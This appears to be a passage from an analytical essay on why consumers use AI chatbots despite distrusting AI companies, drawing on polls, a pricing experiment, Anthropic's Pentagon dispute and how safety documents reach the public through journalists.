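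A more important limitation for vendor transparency is that the experiment presented each plan's features as facts, while real customers can't check whether staff read their conversations. If a customer thinks there is an even chance that a company will keep its promise, the promise is worth about half as much, or $5.60 a month. A company that customers trust could therefore charge more for the same feature. An outside audit that convinced customers could pay for itself, but the experiment doesn't show whether any audit would convince them.

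About 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used an average of 0.34 more of five protective measures, such as deleting their history. Zou notes that this is a larger effect than one point of concern on a five-point scale, but two points of concern would have about the same effect. Causation may also run the other way, because someone looking for the delete button may come across the training policy in the same menu. Still, this is some of the better evidence that disclosure could change what consumers do, and the useful information was a yes or no answer about whether the assistant trained on their data.

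### Why people use products from companies they distrust

In polls taken five months apart, 74% of adults said they distrust the leaders of AI companies and 49% said they use chatbots. Together, these figures imply that at least 23% of adults do both, or nearly half of all chatbot users. The gap between the polls makes this a rough estimate, but some people clearly use chatbots despite their distrust. Use has also grown quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November.

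Habit is part of the explanation. People who mainly use Claude rated habit 3.3 out of 5 as a reason for their choice, and that was the lowest rating for any platform. An assistant is also harder to replace once it has stored someone's files and earlier conversations. Price was also the main reason for 38% of the choices in Zou's experiment.

Four in five users had tried a second assistant, which weakens the explanation that people lack alternatives. But the alternatives come from the same industry. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because they distrust Altman might move to Gemini, whose parent company Sundar Pichai runs, or to Elon Musk's Grok. More than two-thirds of the young adults in the CNBC poll also distrusted each of those men.

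Some people may see little risk to themselves. In Morning Consult's May survey, Americans trusted themselves to use AI responsibly more than they trusted any company or institution. More of them expected AI to improve their daily life than to harm it, though they were pessimistic about its effects on privacy and democracy. People can also limit what they rely on AI for. YouGov found in December 2025 that 68% wouldn't let AI act without their specific approval. Some errors, such as a mistake in a recipe, do little harm, particularly if the user reads the answer before acting on it.

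Quinnipiac's results don't fit this explanation well, since 53% of its respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. But much of that harm wouldn't depend on their own use. A translator who gives up ChatGPT is just as likely to lose work to it, and one person's boycott won't make a dangerous model safer. People who fear AI therefore gain almost nothing by avoiding it and lose a useful tool. Someone worried about privacy, however, can protect their messages by keeping them out of a chatbot. This may be why privacy affects consumers' choices more than catastrophic risk does.

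### Whether safety news moves consumers

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 gave consumers a simple reason to choose one company over another. App downloads and cancellations would show the first reaction, but downloading an app is quick and free, so later surveys are better evidence of a lasting shift. No public study seems to have followed the same consumers from before the dispute until well after it.

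Later surveys show no large move to Claude. In March and April, 73% of Americans still had no opinion of Anthropic. Its net trust had risen by 1.4 points in a year, while Gemini's had risen by 6 without a comparable dispute. Axios ranked Anthropic 15th of 100 well-known brands for reputation in May, so the people who knew the company may have thought well of it. In June, 34% of the AI users in Zou's survey had used Claude in the past month, but few made it their main assistant. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT was still the assistant recent users preferred most often, at 33.7%, and that Gemini had gained the most in 2026.

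A smaller shift could still have mattered to Anthropic. The dispute could have doubled the share of people who mainly use Claude, from 3.5% to 7%, while ChatGPT lost only three or four points. Zou's survey can't rule this out because it has no earlier edition for comparison. The dispute also might not have caused any rise, since Claude was improving quickly at coding, where it was the main assistant for a third of users.

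News of the break-ins seems to have changed general opinion only slightly. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Quinnipiac's figures on whether AI would do more harm than good barely changed between March and September. Over the same months, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72%. People may react more strongly to a possible increase in their electricity bill than to an attack on a company they have never heard of.

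### Documents that reach the public second-hand

Nobody seems to have measured how many ordinary people open a system card or a safety framework, but the number is probably tiny because these documents are so long. But the public does hear about AI safety. According to Lange, 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had been following reports that leading developers wanted AI progress to slow down. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans open-ended questions about AI, 32% brought up corporate responsibility, a topic that included transparency, and were mostly negative about it.

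Most people learn what is in a safety document from journalists, experts, campaigners or former employees, if they learn it at all. This can work well because a specialist can read 200 pages on behalf of thousands of people and notice what the summary leaves out.

Details get lost before information reaches the public, as in coverage of the polls themselves. Quinnipiac reported that 29% had "not so much" trust in AI leaders and 45% had none, and Claims Journal combined these into 74% who "didn't trust" them. The Reuters/Ipsos poll concerned "serious harm to society", but the headline on Lange's article used the word "disaster". Young adults in the CNBC poll said whom they trusted to act responsibly, and Wilkins's headline described their distrust as hatred.

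A safety document is much harder to summarise than a poll. In its October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but called the company's evidence far from adequate. A reporter could accurately lead with either finding, and readers' impressions would differ sharply depending on which one was chosen. Campaigners and the company each have a reason to emphasise the finding that supports their case.

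Companies are badly placed to correct such impressions themselves. According to Common Dreams, Amodei has said that Americans suspect the big technology companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Ludwig (2026) reports in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* that only 33% of Americans had confidence in technology leaders in November, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. A reassuring finding would probably persuade more people if it came from one of those other groups, just as seals in the experiments worked only on people who trusted the issuer.
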